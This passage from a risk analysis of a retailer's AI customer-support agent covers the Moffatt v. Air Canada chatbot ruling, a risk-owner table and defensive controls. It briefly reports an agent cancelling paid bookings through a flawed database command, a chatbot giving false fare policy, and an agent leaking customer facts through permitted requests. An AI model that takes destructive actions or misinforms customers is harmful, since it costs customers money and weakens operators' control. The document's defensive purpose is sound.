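An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it. In another MATRA scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings. The agent leaves one condition out of the database command and cancels the paid ones too. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk at 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database. The retailer's agent has no general database access, so it cannot make this mistake with orders, but it can still tell a customer something false.

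The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows the possible consequences. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and did not get the reduction.

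Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another, so the link to the correct page was no defence.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. Although the tribunal did not treat the chatbot's answer as a contract, the result was close to enforcing the promise. Air Canada had to pay the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare, which was 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

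The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but considers the case a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether clear terms could have helped. The company also did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, since it treated a chatbot and a static page alike.

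Such an answer, for example one based on last year's returns policy, could get through even if every security control in the retailer's system worked. For common questions, the retailer can have code insert the exact policy wording instead of letting the model paraphrase it. When a policy's owner finds an error, staff can use the document versions in the log to find every customer who received it and send them a correction, ideally before they spend money because of it.

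### Remaining risks

Some harm is still possible when all the controls work, and more when one fails. The Australian guidance recommends that company policy define who owns each risk. For the retailer, the list might look like this:

| Risk | Cause | Largest plausible harm | Sign | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen customer mailbox | A thief or former partner can read the customer's email | The intruder learns the customer's address and orders, and redirects a parcel | A new delivery address soon after other account changes | Head of account security |
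| False information from a trusted address | An outdated policy, a false carrier status or a hijacked model | Many customers lose money by relying on it, and the retailer has to compensate them | Several customers quote the same wrong answer | Head of customer support |
| Fraud within the refund limits | False claims from real accounts | $2,000 a day, or $60,000 in 30 days | Similar claims from many accounts, or a budget that runs out early | Head of finance |
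| Errors in the policy layer | A bug, or a change that nobody tested | Exposure of any customer's orders until someone notices | A reply blocked for containing another customer's data, or access to a decoy | Head of engineering |
| Narrow leakage channels | The agent's choice among permitted pages or searches | A few facts about one customer, such as whether a parcel has arrived | Repeated emails that lead to unusual sequences of requests | Head of security |
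| Reviewer mistakes | Haste, or a convincing false story | A refund of an order's full price, or one customer's data sent to an impostor | Reviewers approve planted requests | Head of customer support |
| Compromised suppliers | An attack on the model provider, the mail service or an outside component | Theft of everything the supplier holds, including the text of customers' emails | Use of a credential with no matching ticket | Head of security |

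The refund limits cap one of these losses. Errors in the policy layer and compromised suppliers can cause losses with no fixed limit, so they deserve more of the security budget even if they happen less often. An error that mixed up one ticket in a thousand would expose about ten customers a day, or about 440 over 44 days, which is how long the abuse at Meta lasted.

An attacker who controls a customer's mailbox can also pass the check on account changes, because the confirmation code goes to the same mailbox. The retailer can instead send the code to a phone number on file when someone asks to change the delivery address on an order that has not yet shipped. Customers with no second contact on file can cancel the order, which refunds the original card, and place it again.

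The Australian guidance describes how a supplier's problem could reach a support agent. A company adds an outside scheduling component and gives it broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component and uses permissions that the system approved earlier and never rechecked to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer's policy layer checks every call as it happens. A credential that covers one account and expires in minutes would also give such an attacker little to use.

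Those measures do not cover the model provider, which receives the text of every email the model processes. The retailer can send less text, for example by removing card numbers and fields the task does not need, and can require by contract that the provider delete the text quickly. The provider will still hold some of each day's customer messages for a time, and the retailer cannot protect them there by technical means.
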